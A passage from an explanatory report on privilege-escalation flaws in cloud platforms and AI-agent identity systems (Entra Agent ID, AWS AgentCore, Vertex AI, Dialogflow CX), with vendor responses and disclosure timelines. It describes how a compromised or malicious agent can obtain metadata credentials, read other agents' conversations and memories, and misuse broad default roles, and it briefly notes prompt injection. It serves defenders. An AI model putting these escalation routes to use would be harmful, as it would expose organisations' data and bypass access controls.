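Microsoft denies this. A spokesperson told the news site BleepingComputer that the behaviour was expected and required existing administrative privileges "within the customer's environment", and that "no product changes were made to address this report" (Sharma, 2026, *Microsoft rejects critical Azure vulnerability report, no CVE issued*).

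Both accounts of the change could be true. Microsoft's sentence rules out only a change made in response to O'Leary's report, so the company could have changed the service for another reason. O'Leary's tests are good evidence that the service's behavior changed, but they cannot show why. He is also the main source for CERT/CC's validation, and CERT/CC did not publish the case as planned.

The disagreement about administrator access is harder to resolve. Microsoft first referred to access to the cluster, and later to privileges in the customer's environment more broadly. If Microsoft meant privileges in Azure, the dispute is partly about whether Backup Contributor counts as an administrative role. O'Leary says companies routinely give the role to the people who run backups. If he is right that the role was enough by itself, Microsoft's reason for rejecting the report is weak, because few administrators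 would expect a backup role to give control of an entire cluster.

VulDB's *Microsoft Azure Backup for AKS 2026-03-17 权限提升* (2026), an entry in a vulnerability database, lists the flaw as disputed and ineligible for a CVE number under the catalogue's rules. VulDB gives the flaw a base severity score of 7.2 out of 10, compared with O'Leary's 9.9. The entry is based on O'Leary's submission, so it doesn't independently confirm the flaw. Customers have no official notice of whether their clusters were exposed, or for how long.

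### Config Connector and the missing identity

Google built Config Connector to limit the spread of cloud credentials. Developers often need to create databases or storage on Google Cloud, and if each has a credential for this, copies end up on laptops and in shared code. Varonis' *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature* (2026) explains that Config Connector removes the need for those credentials. A developer submits a description of the resource to Kubernetes, and Config Connector creates it on Google Cloud using its own service account.

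The description can also be a request to grant someone a role on Google Cloud. Config Connector may manage resources for a whole organisation, so administrators sometimes give its account organisation-wide permissions. According to *ConfigConfusion* (O'Leary, 2026), a person with no Google Cloud permissions could then use Config Connector to become an owner of the entire organisation. They would need access to one team's section of a Kubernetes cluster and permission to submit role requests. Varonis traces the problem to a gap between two access systems, each of which performs its own check correctly.

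| What needs checking | Which system checks it |
|---|---|
| Whether the developer may submit a request to grant a role | Kubernetes |
| Whether Config Connector's account may grant the role | Google Cloud |
| Whether the developer may cause that role to be granted | Neither |

Google's response changed after O'Leary submitted his report on 8 March 2026. On 27 March a Google engineer replied "Nice catch!", filed a bug, and asked him to check his payment settings for a possible reward. On 7 April Google told him that its reward panel had found the software to be working as intended and that he would get no reward, although the product team might still make a fix. On 1 May, by O'Leary's account, Google told MITRE that it did not believe the issue was a vulnerability. When he published on 18 June, the bug report was still open, with a high priority and the status "accepted".

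Lyons (2026) reported Google's position in *Google told researcher 'Nice catch!' Then denied bug bounty*, an article for The Register. A spokesperson said that an attacker could exploit the behaviour only if the organisation had itself given Config Connector's account the Organization Admin role and the attacker had already gained access. In Google's view, then, the customer's decisions created the danger.

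Varonis calls this technically accurate but says that Google's documentation doesn't make the connection between those decisions obvious. An administrator may decide what Config Connector can do on Google Cloud and separately decide what a team can submit to Kubernetes, without realising that together they let the team use Config Connector's authority. Working out exactly which permissions Config Connector needs is difficult, so administrators may be tempted to grant broad ones. O'Leary, by contrast, overstates the risk when he writes that every organisation running Config Connector is exposed, since the most serious outcome depends on both decisions.

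O'Leary also argues that Google had already patched the same pattern in ImageRunner and ConfusedComposer. The three cases are alike in that each service used its own authority without checking whether the requester was entitled to the result. But Google had chosen the account behind the service in the two earlier cases, while with Config Connector the customer decides how much authority the account receives. That difference helps explain why Google treats the Config Connector case as a configuration issue, but not why its engineer first accepted the report as a bug.

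Fixing this would be awkward. Config Connector could check whether the developer has the relevant Google Cloud permission, but it is meant to let developers work without a Google Cloud identity. Many developers would therefore have no permissions to check, like the students who used the grade-keeping program. Varonis adds that giving every developer an identity would undermine the design, and that checking permissions would require extra calls to Google Cloud whenever Config Connector processed a resource.

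By late August 2026, Varonis reported that Google still regarded Config Connector as working as designed. Google's recommended measures reduce the authority available through the service but don't change how it handles individual requests. Amazon and Microsoft offer comparable tools whose identities have narrower permissions. Amazon has a separate controller for each cloud service, so someone who misused the storage controller could not use it to change permissions elsewhere. Microsoft's tool lets each section of a cluster have its own identity. Varonis considers both designs still vulnerable to confused deputy attacks, but an attacker could do less damage with them.

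## What weaknesses did Microsoft's agent identities inherit?

Many companies run AI agents under service accounts meant for ordinary software. Microsoft has instead created Entra Agent ID, a set of new identity types for agents in Entra ID, the directory where its customers manage users and applications. Microsoft explains that agents make their own decisions and can behave unpredictably, while many of the directory's most powerful permissions were designed for careful human administrators. But the new identities extend the directory's existing ones and inherited some of their problems, which security researchers spent much of 2026 identifying.

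Their findings apply to a growing number of companies. Microsoft has released Agent ID for general use. According to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, the product's documentation change log, Microsoft began automatically moving older agents to Agent ID in September 2026, starting with those built with its Copilot Studio tool.

### Four new objects from three old ones

Each organisation that uses Entra ID has its own section of the directory, called a tenant. When a developer registers an ordinary application, Entra ID creates an application object, which describes the program, and a service principal, which is the identity the program runs under. If other organisations use the program, each of their tenants gets its own service principal that refers to the same application object. A third type of object, the user, represents a person.

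Agent ID extends these three types into four. Suppose a retailer builds an agent that answers suppliers' questions about invoices and runs a separate copy for each country. The blueprint is the template for the copies. The blueprint principal represents the blueprint in the retailer's tenant and creates an agent identity for each copy to work under. A copy that needs its own mailbox can also have an agent user, because email and chat services are designed for user accounts.

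| New object | Type it extends | Purpose | Credential | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | Application | Template for one kind of agent | Holds the credential for all its agents | Lists what agents may inherit |
| Blueprint principal | Service principal | Represents the blueprint in a tenant and creates agent identities | None of its own | Receives grants that agents can inherit |
| Agent identity | Service principal | Identity of one agent | None of its own | Has its own and inherits others |
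| Agent user | User | Optional account for email and chat | None of its own | Has its own, including through groups |

Microsoft calls an agent identity "a special service principal" without credentials of its own. When the French invoice agent needs to read a record, its software uses the blueprint's credential to get a token for the French agent identity, then exchanges that token for an access token to the invoice service. The access token carries the French agent's permissions. Anyone who controls the blueprint's credential can therefore use the permissions of every agent identity created from that blueprint.

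Administrators can grant permissions to each agent identity separately, or grant them once to the blueprint principal for all the agents to inherit. Compass Security, a company that tests computer security, explains that inheritance depends on two settings. The blueprint must allow agents to inherit the permission, and an administrator must grant it to the blueprint principal. Let $D(a)$ be the permissions that agent identity $a$ receives directly, $G$ those that the blueprint principal receives, and $H$ those that the blueprint allows agents to inherit. The agent's permissions are then

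$$P(a) = D(a) \cup (G \cap H)$$

If the retailer uses this method to let the agents read supplier records, every copy gets the permission, including any created later. This saves work but makes the permissions harder to review. Semperis, which sells identity security software, found that the test version of Microsoft's programming interface listed the inherited permissions but the standard version did not. An auditing tool that used the standard version could therefore report only $D(a)$ and miss the inherited permissions.

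### Old properties and new restrictions

In programming, a new type that inherits from an older one starts with all the older type's properties. Semperis examined Microsoft's published data model and found that an agent identity inherits more than 40 properties from the service principal. These include fields for passwords and keys, even though an agent identity is not allowed to have either. The agent user type inherits from the ordinary user type and adds no properties.

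Microsoft therefore has to restrict agents through additional code. For example, if someone tries to add a password to an agent identity, Microsoft's interface rejects the request because separate code checks for that type of object. Other operations on service principals and users need similar checks wherever Microsoft wants different rules for agents. Semperis warns that an operation without the right check could give someone authority they shouldn't have.

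Such mistakes can extend a right meant only for agents to all service principals, as Silverfort found in one clear case. They can also cause a restriction on agents to fail because the code treats agents as ordinary users.

### An agent administrator with power over other software

Microsoft created the Agent ID Administrator role for people who manage agents and documented it as covering only agent-related objects. Silverfort found that someone with only this role could also change the owners of ordinary service principals. An owner can add a credential to a service principal and then act as it, so someone with the role could use those service principals' permissions. In Silverfort's demonstration, one of the service principals held the Global Administrator role, which gives control of the whole directory.

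Silverfort's likely explanation is that Microsoft did not limit the check to the agent subtype. The role includes permission to change the owners of agent identities and blueprint principals, both of which are service principals. Let $S$ be all the service principals in a tenant and $A$ the ones that belong to agents. The role should have reached only $A$, but it reached $S$, so its excess authority covered

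$$S \setminus A$$

Silverfort inferred this from how the system behaved. Entra ID refused the same action on application objects, which supports the explanation. Blueprints extend application objects just as agent identities extend service principals, so Microsoft had to separate agents from ordinary software in both places. It seems to have succeeded for application objects but not for service principals, which looks more like an omitted check than a decision to make the role so powerful.

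Silverfort identified the flaw on 24 February 2026 and reported it on 1 March. Microsoft opened a case two days later and confirmed the behaviour on 26 March. By 4 April a fix had reached the pre-release stage and the researchers could no longer reproduce the problem. On 9 April, 39 days after the report, Microsoft confirmed that the fix was in place everywhere. It also paid Silverfort a bounty. Silverfort published its account on 23 April.

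During the same weeks, Microsoft rejected O'Leary's report about Azure Backup. It may have treated the agent role issue differently because it had documented a clear limit on that role and could hardly describe the wider access as expected.

Silverfort also noticed that Microsoft's documentation labelled the role as privileged but the administration website did not, so an administrator might have assigned it without much thought. Microsoft agreed to correct the discrepancy.

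Silverfort examined its customers' tenants to estimate the possible impact. About 99% had at least one privileged service principal. Slightly more than half used agent identities, and almost half of those tenants had more than 100 agent identities.

These figures do not show how many companies were exposed. Silverfort does not give the sample size, and an identity security company's customers may well be larger or more complex than most companies. An attacker also needed an account with the Agent ID Administrator role, which Silverfort says was not yet widely used. Nearly every tenant in the sample (99%) had something worth taking over, but an attacker could probably have taken it over in far fewer of them.

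Taking over software by adding a credential to it was already a known problem in Entra ID. Semperis notes that people with the older Application Administrator role could add credentials to any service principal in their tenant. Microsoft accurately described the role as managing applications, but administrators could easily overlook that this might include using all of an application's permissions. Microsoft later introduced a lock that reduces some of this risk.

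In 2024, Semperis found that people with the same role could use some of Microsoft's own service principals to add people to privileged roles. The Agent ID Administrator flaw gave a similar power to people whose role's description did not mention ordinary applications.

### Are agent users treated as users?

There is less clear evidence of the opposite mistake, in which a restriction on agents fails. Microsoft has said agent users can't hold privileged administrator roles. Semperis tried to assign them all 32 roles Microsoft marks as privileged, and succeeded with three. Two of these only allow reading, though one of those two covers data across the whole directory and Microsoft 365, the company's office software.

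Semperis presents this as an example of the danger of inheriting from the user type. But all three roles are on Microsoft's published list of roles that agents may have, so Microsoft may have intended to allow them and described the restriction too broadly. In explaining the list, Microsoft also says agents can have only lower-privileged roles, such as reader roles, yet the list includes Exchange Administrator and SharePoint Administrator, which manage a company's email and shared documents.

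Companies can also make the opposite assumption, that every rule for users covers agent users. Conditional Access lets administrators set conditions on access, such as requiring a company device. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID* includes a clarification that policies assigned to users do not apply to agent users, even if the administrator selects "all users". The administrator has to select agents separately. A company that assumed otherwise could have left its agents without those protections.

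Microsoft says its audit logs list actions by agent identities as actions by service principals, and actions by agent users as actions by users. To find out whether an AI agent changed a record, an investigator therefore has to look up the object's identifier or check the separate sign-in logs. Older monitoring tools may not do either.

### One credential for hundreds of identities

Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026), a series of posts that began in June, examines what happens if someone gains control of a blueprint. An ordinary application has one service principal in each tenant that uses it. A blueprint has one blueprint principal and can have up to 250 agent identities per tenant, each with an optional agent user. The most identities that its credential can cover in one tenant is therefore

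$$1 + 250 + 250 = 501$$

If the retailer creates a blueprint and uses all 501 identities, anyone who obtains the blueprint's credential can act as any of them. With an ordinary application, a stolen credential gives access to one identity in that tenant.

Microsoft exempts blueprints managed by its own platforms from the limit of 250. These platforms include Copilot Studio and Foundry, another tool for building agents. For outside platforms, Microsoft says the limit applies to requests they make under their own permissions, so requests on behalf of a signed-in user can also be exempt. (People who are not administrators have a separate limit of 250 on the objects they own.) So 501 is a useful figure for an outside platform's blueprint, but some blueprints could cover more, and most will probably cover far fewer because many agents don't need a mailbox.

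The number of identities is also a poor guide to the damage an attacker could do. Two hundred agents that can only read a public product list matter less than one that manages the company's email. If $B$ is the set of identities created from a blueprint, including agent users, the permissions available to someone with its credential are

$$\bigcup_{a \in B} P(a)$$

If every invoice agent can read the same supplier records, adding another one does not increase what someone with the blueprint's credential can access. If the retailer creates a payroll agent from the same blueprint, that person can access payroll as well. Creating the payroll agent from a separate blueprint would prevent this, so how a company groups its agents can matter more than how many it has.

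Sharing a credential is not necessarily worse than giving every agent its own. Suppose the retailer registered 250 ordinary applications instead, and each had an independent 1% chance of losing its credential in a year. The chance of at least one loss would be

$$1 - 0.99^{250} \approx 92\%$$

Each loss would expose one agent. With a shared credential, the chance of a loss would be only 1%, but that loss would expose all 250 agents. The expected number of exposed agents is 2.5 in both cases. These numbers are illustrative, and attackers would probably try harder to steal the shared credential. But the retailer could also spend more on protecting it, and would have only one credential to replace after a theft.

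A blueprint's security depends partly on the type of credential a company chooses. Blueprints accept the same types as ordinary applications, including client secrets, which work like passwords and often end up in code or configuration files. Semperis quotes Microsoft's warning against using client secrets for blueprints in production. Microsoft recommends certificates or federated credentials, which let the software prove its identity through another trusted system without storing a secret.

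Compass Security found that a blueprint's owner can also act as any of its agents without stealing a credential, by adding a new one to the blueprint. If Ana owns the invoice agents' blueprint, she can use all their permissions, just as she could use any role's permissions when she could attach that role to her own cloud function. Compass therefore recommends protecting the owners of powerful agents' blueprints as carefully as other highly privileged accounts.

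### Blueprints from other companies

A software vendor can publish a blueprint for customers to use in their own tenants, while the vendor keeps the blueprint's credential. An attacker who steals that credential can act as the vendor's agents in every customer's tenant, with whatever permissions each customer granted.

Datadog Security Labs compares this to the Midnight Blizzard incident, in which attackers compromised an application from one tenant and gained elevated privileges in another. Ordinary applications shared between companies already carry this risk, but with blueprints a single theft can affect more identities.

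Before an outside blueprint can be added, the customer's administrator has to approve both the creation of the blueprint principal and its permissions. But the customer does not have to approve each new agent. Semperis tried to remove the blueprint's right to create agent identities and could not. Compass Security found that new agents can inherit permissions the customer has already approved, so an administrator who thinks they are approving one agent may also be approving future ones.

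In its July instalment, Datadog Security Labs recommends treating a permission granted to such an agent as one granted to the outside company. Where possible, it suggests creating a blueprint in the customer's own tenant, so that the customer controls the credential. Customers cannot manage or view an outside blueprint's credentials, though sign-in logs show which type it has used. An extra credential that an attacker had added but not yet used would not appear in those logs.

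### Compass Security's tests of the restrictions

Microsoft blocks some roles and permissions for agents, such as the Global Administrator role, even if an administrator wants to grant them. Compass Security tested these restrictions by trying to give agent identities 1,041 permissions across 79 services and other resources. Entra ID blocked 97 of them and allowed 944.

It therefore allowed about 91%, but that percentage is a poor measure of safety because many permissions are narrow and a useful agent needs some of them. More importantly, Compass rated six of the allowed permissions as dangerous. All six were in Microsoft Graph, the main interface for managing Entra ID and Microsoft 365, and some could help an attacker take control of an entire tenant.

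Microsoft does not let agents have the permission to manage all applications, but Compass could grant one of the six, a similar but slightly narrower permission that still allowed changes to applications' credentials. Banning dangerous permissions one by one has the same drawback that a list of forbidden file names would have had at Tymshare. For built-in directory roles, Microsoft instead lists what agents may have, but a list of allowed roles can still include powerful ones, as the Exchange Administrator role shows.

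An agent has none of these six permissions until an administrator grants them. A dangerous grant can reasonably be called a misconfiguration, but Microsoft is partly at fault if Entra ID allows a permission that Microsoft says it blocks. Microsoft tells customers that agents may not have tenant-wide write access or control, and an administrator could rely on that statement.

The restrictions in Entra ID also do not cover Azure's separate roles for resources such as servers and databases. Compass Security encountered no limits on assigning these roles to agent identities, and could make an agent identity an Owner, which gives it full control of the resources. This may be intentional, because some agents manage cloud infrastructure. But a company that reviewed only an agent's Entra ID roles would miss this access.

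Compass also tested who could take control of agents. It ran roughly 460 tests using different administrative roles, permissions and relationships, such as owning an object. Each test tried an action like adding a credential, adding an owner or granting a permission. Sixty attempts (about 13%) succeeded, but these include changes that an agent's owner or administrator is supposed to be able to make.

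Compass found that Application Administrators and Cloud Application Administrators were refused control of agent-related objects, a substantial improvement over the older system. Both roles can take over ordinary service principals, and agent identities are a type of service principal, so Microsoft evidently added a check to keep these administrators out. Adding such checks can therefore prevent inherited overreach.

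Microsoft also closed off one way of taking over software by preventing anyone from adding credentials directly to agent identities, blueprint principals or agent users. With an ordinary application, someone may be able to add a credential to the service principal as well as the application object. Datadog Security Labs compares the restriction to a lock that companies can enable for ordinary applications. The restriction is automatic in Agent ID, so defenders need to watch only the blueprint for new credentials. Microsoft says defenders who discover an attack can disable the blueprint to stop all its agents from authenticating.

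Compass's research took about two weeks, and the company warns that Microsoft may have changed some of the behaviour since. The research did not consider Conditional Access, so strict sign-in rules might have blocked some of the successful attempts. The findings are still more informative than a review of the documentation alone. For example, Compass could assign the Security Reader role to agents when it was missing from Microsoft's list of allowed roles, though the list now includes it.

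### Later changes to roles and ownership

Microsoft rewrote its description of the Agent ID Administrator role in June, according to *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* (2026), a daily record of edits. Microsoft previously said the role could manage all aspects of agents. The new description names the four agent objects and gives specific powers, such as permanently deleting them and ending agent users' sessions. It also lists powers that extend beyond agents, including reading all properties of audit logs and sign-in reports. The role is therefore still broader than its name suggests, but administrators can now see this before assigning it.

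Companies have limited options for restricting the administrator role to particular agents. Entra ID normally lets a company group objects into administrative units and give someone authority over only one unit, but Microsoft says that agent identities, blueprints and blueprint principals cannot be added to these units. A company that wants its French staff to manage only the French invoice agent has to make them owners of that agent, because the administrator role would let them manage every agent.

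Microsoft's June documentation said that customers could not assign custom roles to agents, but *Microsoft Entra Agent ID* records that they now can. This could help with least privilege, since a company can create a role with only the permissions that one agent needs. Microsoft still blocks agents from having highly privileged built-in roles, but it now has to enforce its restrictions correctly for custom roles too.

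The same log lists a new policy, still in preview, for unused agents. If administrators turn it on, it notifies the agents' owners after 60 days of inactivity, disables the agents after 90 and deletes them after 455. It could be useful for agents whose owners have left, but it will not detect an active agent that has more permissions than it needs.

Microsoft has also added a setting that lets any user in a tenant create a blueprint and its blueprint principal. When the setting is off, users need the Agent ID Developer or Agent ID Administrator role to do this. Someone who creates a blueprint through the Developer role automatically becomes its owner. If the new setting works the same way, many ordinary employees could own blueprints. A new blueprint can create agents but does not by itself give them access to company data. The danger arises if an administrator later approves powerful permissions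 for an agent without checking who owns its blueprint.

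## What can an agent reach through its default cloud identity?

An agent on a cloud platform runs on a machine with an identity attached, and the agent can use that identity's permissions. If developers don't choose an identity, the platform or its set-up tool usually supplies one. In 2026, security researchers examined agent platforms from Amazon and Google and found that control of one agent could give access to other agents' conversations, code and stored files. The vendors fixed some of these problems and said others were not faults.

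### How a program gets its machine's credentials

A program on a cloud machine needs credentials before it can read a stored file or query a database. Cloud platforms run a metadata service so that developers don't have to store long-lived keys with their code. A program on the machine requests credentials from this service and receives temporary ones for the identity attached to that machine. Because they are temporary, a stolen credential soon expires.

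The metadata service does not check which program on the machine is making the request. BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* describes how Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's platform for running AI agents, runs each agent in a small virtual machine. AgentCore switches into the role attached to the agent and delivers that role's temporary credentials to the machine. Any code that gets onto the machine can read those credentials and use all the role's permissions, as Ana's cloud function could.

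AWS's ordinary virtual machines work the same way. This is reasonable if the machine's owner wrote or chose every program on it, but that is less often true of agents. Many agents have a code interpreter, a separate environment that runs code the model has just written, possibly to answer a stranger's question. Some agents use tools that another company wrote. An agent may also follow instructions that an outsider has hidden in a web page or email (prompt injection).

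Companies often rely on guardrails, which filter what a model reads and writes, but these cannot protect credentials from code that never passes through the model. BeyondTrust, which sells software for controlling privileged access, found that one AgentCore permission gives its holder full control of an agent's machine through the commands they can run on it, which lets them obtain the role's credentials. AWS's ready-made policy for full access to AgentCore includes this permission, although AWS recommends withholding it from anyone who doesn't need to run commands directly. By default, CloudTrail records who created an agent but not who later ran commands on its machine. A separate log for each agent records the commands.

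Sometimes the simplest protection is to attach no role. According to BeyondTrust, customers can create AgentCore's code interpreters and web browsers without one, and those machines then have no credentials to steal. The environment that runs the agent must have a role, so that role's permissions matter a great deal.

### The role that AgentCore's starter toolkit created

In April 2026 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published a study of AWS's starter toolkit for AgentCore. The toolkit lets a developer deploy an agent with little preparation by creating the agent's runtime (the environment it runs in), a memory store for its conversations, a repository for its container image, and a role. But the role's permissions covered these kinds of resource throughout the AWS account, not just the ones the toolkit had created for that agent. Unit 42 called the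 result "Agent God Mode".

Suppose a retailer used the toolkit to deploy two agents in one account, one to answer the public's questions about opening hours and one to help staff with payroll. An attacker who took control of the opening-hours agent could use its role to read what staff had told the payroll agent. They could also alter the payroll agent's memory, which might affect its later answers.

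They would first need the identifier of the payroll agent's memory store. These identifiers are hard to guess, but they gave little protection because the role also allowed an agent to download any container image in the account, and Unit 42 found a memory identifier inside an agent's image. The images can also contain agents' source code, and the permission extended to images of programs unrelated to AI.

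The danger of access to code interpreters is less obvious. Permission to invoke an interpreter can let an agent do more than run calculations, because the interpreter can have its own role, separate from the agent's. Suppose the payroll agent's interpreter has permission to read the salary database. The opening-hours agent doesn't, but its default role allows it to invoke every interpreter in the account. It can therefore read the database by sending code to the payroll interpreter, which runs the code with its own permissions.

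In the notation used for Ana's cloud function, let $R_a$ be the role of agent $a$, let $J(a)$ be the interpreters that the agent may invoke, and let $R_j$ be the role of interpreter $j$. Then

$$P(R_a) \cup \bigcup_{j \in J(a)} P(R_j) \subseteq M(a)$$

The agent gains at least all the permissions in this union because an interpreter is built to run the code it receives, whereas in the toy network a union like this was only an upper limit on a program's authority. An auditor could easily miss these permissions, since the opening-hours agent's policy would mention interpreters but not salaries.

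The default role also let any agent invoke any other agent. The authority this adds is harder to measure, because the response depends on the second agent's model. The payroll agent might refuse a request for salary information from the opening-hours agent, but an administrator can't rely on that.

Unit 42 reported its findings to AWS on 17 November 2025, and AWS sent clarifications on 28 January 2026. AWS said the roles that the toolkit creates automatically do not follow the principle of least privilege and "should never be used in a production system". It added a warning to its documentation that the default roles are "designed for development and testing purposes". Both AWS and Unit 42 advise customers to write a narrower role for each production agent.

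AWS's answer was unusually frank, but the developers who use a starter toolkit may be the least likely to read the warning, because they use the toolkit partly to avoid learning about roles and policies. According to Mitigant's *AgentCore or AgentSore*, the current advice is to stop using the toolkit and adopt AgentCore's newer command-line tool.

*AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company Zenity published an attack on AgentCore on 8 October 2026. Anyone able to chat with a publicly available agent could obtain its AWS credentials with one message. Because the default role was broad, those credentials gave access to all AgentCore agents in the same account and region, including their source code, private conversations and stored keys for other services. Obtaining the credentials had become harder in February. Zenity says that AWS narrowed the default role between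 June and late September, though AWS does not consider the matter a vulnerability.

### XM Cyber's findings on Vertex AI

Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running AI systems, hosts agents through a service called Agent Engine. When researchers examined Agent Engine, its agents ran by default under a service agent, an account that Google manages. In *Double Agent* (15 January 2026), Shparaga and Hasson of the security company XM Cyber described two ways for someone with limited permissions to gain a service agent's permissions.

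One way to obtain the service agent's credentials started with permission to update an agent. An update can change the agent's tools, which are ordinary code, and that code runs on a machine with the service agent attached. The credentials gave access to chat sessions, agents' memories and files in the project's storage, although updating an agent didn't require permission to read any of these. The same check was missing in ConfusedFunction.

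The other way involved Ray, a software library for spreading large computing jobs over many machines. When Vertex AI ran a group of machines for Ray, it automatically attached another service agent to the main machine. Shparaga and Hasson found that a person with only the Vertex AI Viewer role, which is meant to be read-only, could get full control of that machine through Google's console. That person could then use the service agent to read and change stored files, logs and data in BigQuery, Google's service for analysing large datasets.

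Google told the researchers that the services were "working as intended", but passed the report to its product team to decide whether a fix was needed. In the meantime, the researchers advised customers to restrict who could update agents and who had the Viewer role's permissions on Ray machines.

Google's answer is easier to defend for the agent update than for Ray. Someone who is allowed to replace an agent's code should expect to be able to do whatever the agent can do, just as Ana could with the role attached to her cloud function. The excess access in that case comes mainly from giving every agent an account that can read all the project's files. In the Ray case, an administrator who gives a colleague a role called Viewer has no reason to expect that the colleague can then take over a machine and change the company's data.

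### Unit 42's findings on Vertex AI

XM Cyber had considered a person with permission to update an agent. In March 2026, Unit 42's *Double Agents* considered a company that deploys an agent without knowing that it is malicious, which is plausible because developers now share ready-made agents. Unit 42 built such an agent, and when someone used it, one of its tools obtained the default service agent's credentials.

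The credentials allowed Unit 42 to read every file in the customer project's storage. An agent built to answer weather questions would have had the same access as one built to search the company's archives.

The credentials also gave access to some of Google's own material. Unit 42 could download private container images that form the core of Agent Engine and see the names of other restricted images, in repositories that ordinary customer accounts could not open. The researchers also found deployment files that referred to Google's internal projects and storage. These files were in a separate project that Google manages for each deployed agent. This part of the excess access was a risk to Google, and customers could have done nothing about it.

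Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts and resources Vertex AI uses. It also recommended that customers replace the default service agent with their own service account. A customer can then give the weather agent's account no access to storage. Google has also changed how agents are deployed, so the researchers' original demonstration may no longer work. More recently, it has begun to offer agents their own identities.

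A customer-supplied account reduces what an attacker can do with the credentials, but code on the machine can still obtain them. The customer also has to work out which permissions the agent needs.

### What Google's controls blocked

Neither study gave the researchers unlimited access, partly because of the scopes of the tokens they obtained. If $S(t)$ is the set of actions covered by the scope of token $t$, and $R$ is the identity it belongs to, the token allows

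$$P(R) \cap S(t)$$

The service agent on the Ray machine had permission to sign data for other service accounts and to create access tokens for them. An attacker could have used these permissions to move from one account to the next, as in the download-link example, but the token's scope did not cover these operations. Shparaga and Hasson confirmed in their tests that Google blocked both.

Agent Engine's default scopes were very broad. They included Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, and customers could not edit them. But the service agent had no permission by default to use a company's data in these services, and Unit 42 called this missing permission an effective boundary. The broad scopes would matter only if somebody later granted such a permission.

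These cases show the value of having two separate limits, since one blocked access that the other allowed. But that left only one working safeguard. On the Ray machine, for example, a broader scope would have let a person with the Viewer role act as other service accounts.

Google also blocked access to one of the internal storage locations whose names Unit 42 found in the deployment files. The researchers could download Google's private images, but Google said its controls prevented the service agent from changing the production versions. The evidence for these controls is Google's own assurance, which Unit 42 accepted after discussing the risk with Google's security team. If the researchers had been able to replace an image that every customer's agents use, the problem could have spread well beyond one project.

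### Dialogflow CX and the shared environment

Dialogflow CX is Google's service for building customer service chatbots and voice assistants. According to Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026), companies use it for customer support, financial services and health care. Dialogflow CX agents follow "Playbooks", which set out how a conversation should proceed and can contain pieces of Python code called Code Blocks.

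Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (7 July 2026) found that all the agents with Code Blocks in a Google Cloud project ran that code in one shared environment, which Google managed and customers could not inspect. Google did not prevent one agent's code from altering the program that ran the code of all the others. Someone with permission to edit one agent's Playbooks could therefore read the other agents' conversations and make those agents send any message, such as a request for a customer's password.

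An administrator could have carefully followed the principle of least privilege and still had this problem. Google lets customers limit the editing permission to one agent. But if the retailer had allowed a contractor to edit only the chatbot for store opening hours, the contractor could still have interfered with the chatbot for refunds, because the environment that ran their code did not separate the two agents.

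The Hacker News (2026) distinguishes this flaw from the many recent ones that depend on fooling a model. The code could read the conversation and reply in the agent's name without the attacker having to persuade the model of anything, so better resistance to prompt injection would not have helped.

Varonis also found that code in the shared environment could obtain credentials from the metadata service. This exposure was much less serious than the one on Vertex AI because the credentials belonged to a Google account with few permissions. Varonis still considered it a serious design flaw, since Google might have given the account more permissions later.

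The code could also contact outside computers even when the customer had set up a perimeter, a Google Cloud feature intended to keep data inside approved projects. The environment was in effect outside the perimeter. Google's logs did not show changes to the shared program, so customers would have struggled to detect an attack.

Varonis reported the problems in November 2025. Google released a first fix in April 2026 and finished in June. Varonis knew of no attacks that had used the flaw. Customers didn't have to install anything, but Varonis and Google advised them to review past changes to their Playbooks.

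### A package name in the AgentCore library

BeyondTrust's September 2026 finding concerned a library that connects developers' programs to AgentCore. One of the library's functions installs software packages in a code interpreter. *A Package Name Was All It Took* (Smith, 2026) reports that BeyondTrust researcher Sergio Garcia found a fault in how this function checked package names. A name could include a command, which the interpreter's machine would run. If the customer had attached a role to the interpreter, the command could obtain the role's credentials.

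The library's first check rejected names that contained any of a short list of characters. It failed because the list was incomplete, which was also Hardy's objection to lists of forbidden file names. In April AWS replaced the list with a rule describing acceptable names, but the rule was too loose and Garcia got past that as well. AWS acknowledged that the original list was incomplete in a bulletin on 17 June (*CVE-2026-12530*, 2026). In July it tightened the rule and also made the library pass each name on strictly as text, so that the machine would no longer treat part of it as a command.

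The flaw matters as a privilege escalation when an application lets outsiders influence the choice of package but not the code. An outsider, who may have no AWS permissions of their own, could then gain the use of the interpreter's role. Someone who can already send the interpreter any code gains little from the flaw, because the interpreter is meant to run code.

Customers have to upgrade the library themselves. AWS (2026) told those who could not upgrade to avoid passing "untrusted or model-generated input" to the function. This advice is sensible, but it rules out an obvious use of the function, because an agent that writes its own code will often choose its own packages too. Applications that let agents choose packages must strictly check the package names before passing them to the library.

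### How the findings compare

The five pieces of research contain six main findings, because XM Cyber reported two separate problems in Vertex AI.

| Finding | Starting permission | Authority gained | Kind of fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCore starter toolkit | Control of one agent with the default role | Other agents' memories, interpreters, images and runtimes in the account | Over-broad default | Warning in the documentation; customers write narrower roles |
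| Vertex AI: updating an agent | Permission to update an agent | Chats, agents' memories and stored files | Over-broad default, with no check that the person may use the attached account | No fix announced with the report; customers restrict updates |
| Vertex AI: Ray | Read-only Viewer role | Full control of the main machine; changes to files and data | Read-only role that gives control of a machine | No fix announced with the report; customers restrict the role's permissions |
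| Vertex AI: malicious agent | Control of one deployed agent | All stored files in the project; some of Google's private images | Over-broad default | Revised documentation; customers supply their own account |
| Dialogflow CX | Permission to edit one agent's Playbooks | Conversations and replies of other agents in the project | Software flaw: no separation between agents' code | Google fixed the service |
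| AgentCore library | Influence over a package name | Commands in the interpreter, and its role if it has one | Software flaw: incomplete input check | Customers upgrade the library |

The starting permissions are not directly comparable, because a company grants an employee or contractor permission to update an agent, whereas an attacker must first obtain control of one. The AgentCore toolkit's role was harmless unless someone could misdirect an agent that used it. The Ray problem required no such first step, so any dishonest employee with the Viewer role could have exploited it.

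The vendors fixed both software flaws in their own code. They considered the over-broad defaults less like vulnerabilities, and at first offered advice and better documentation but left customers to make the changes themselves.

### Is an unsafe default a vulnerability?

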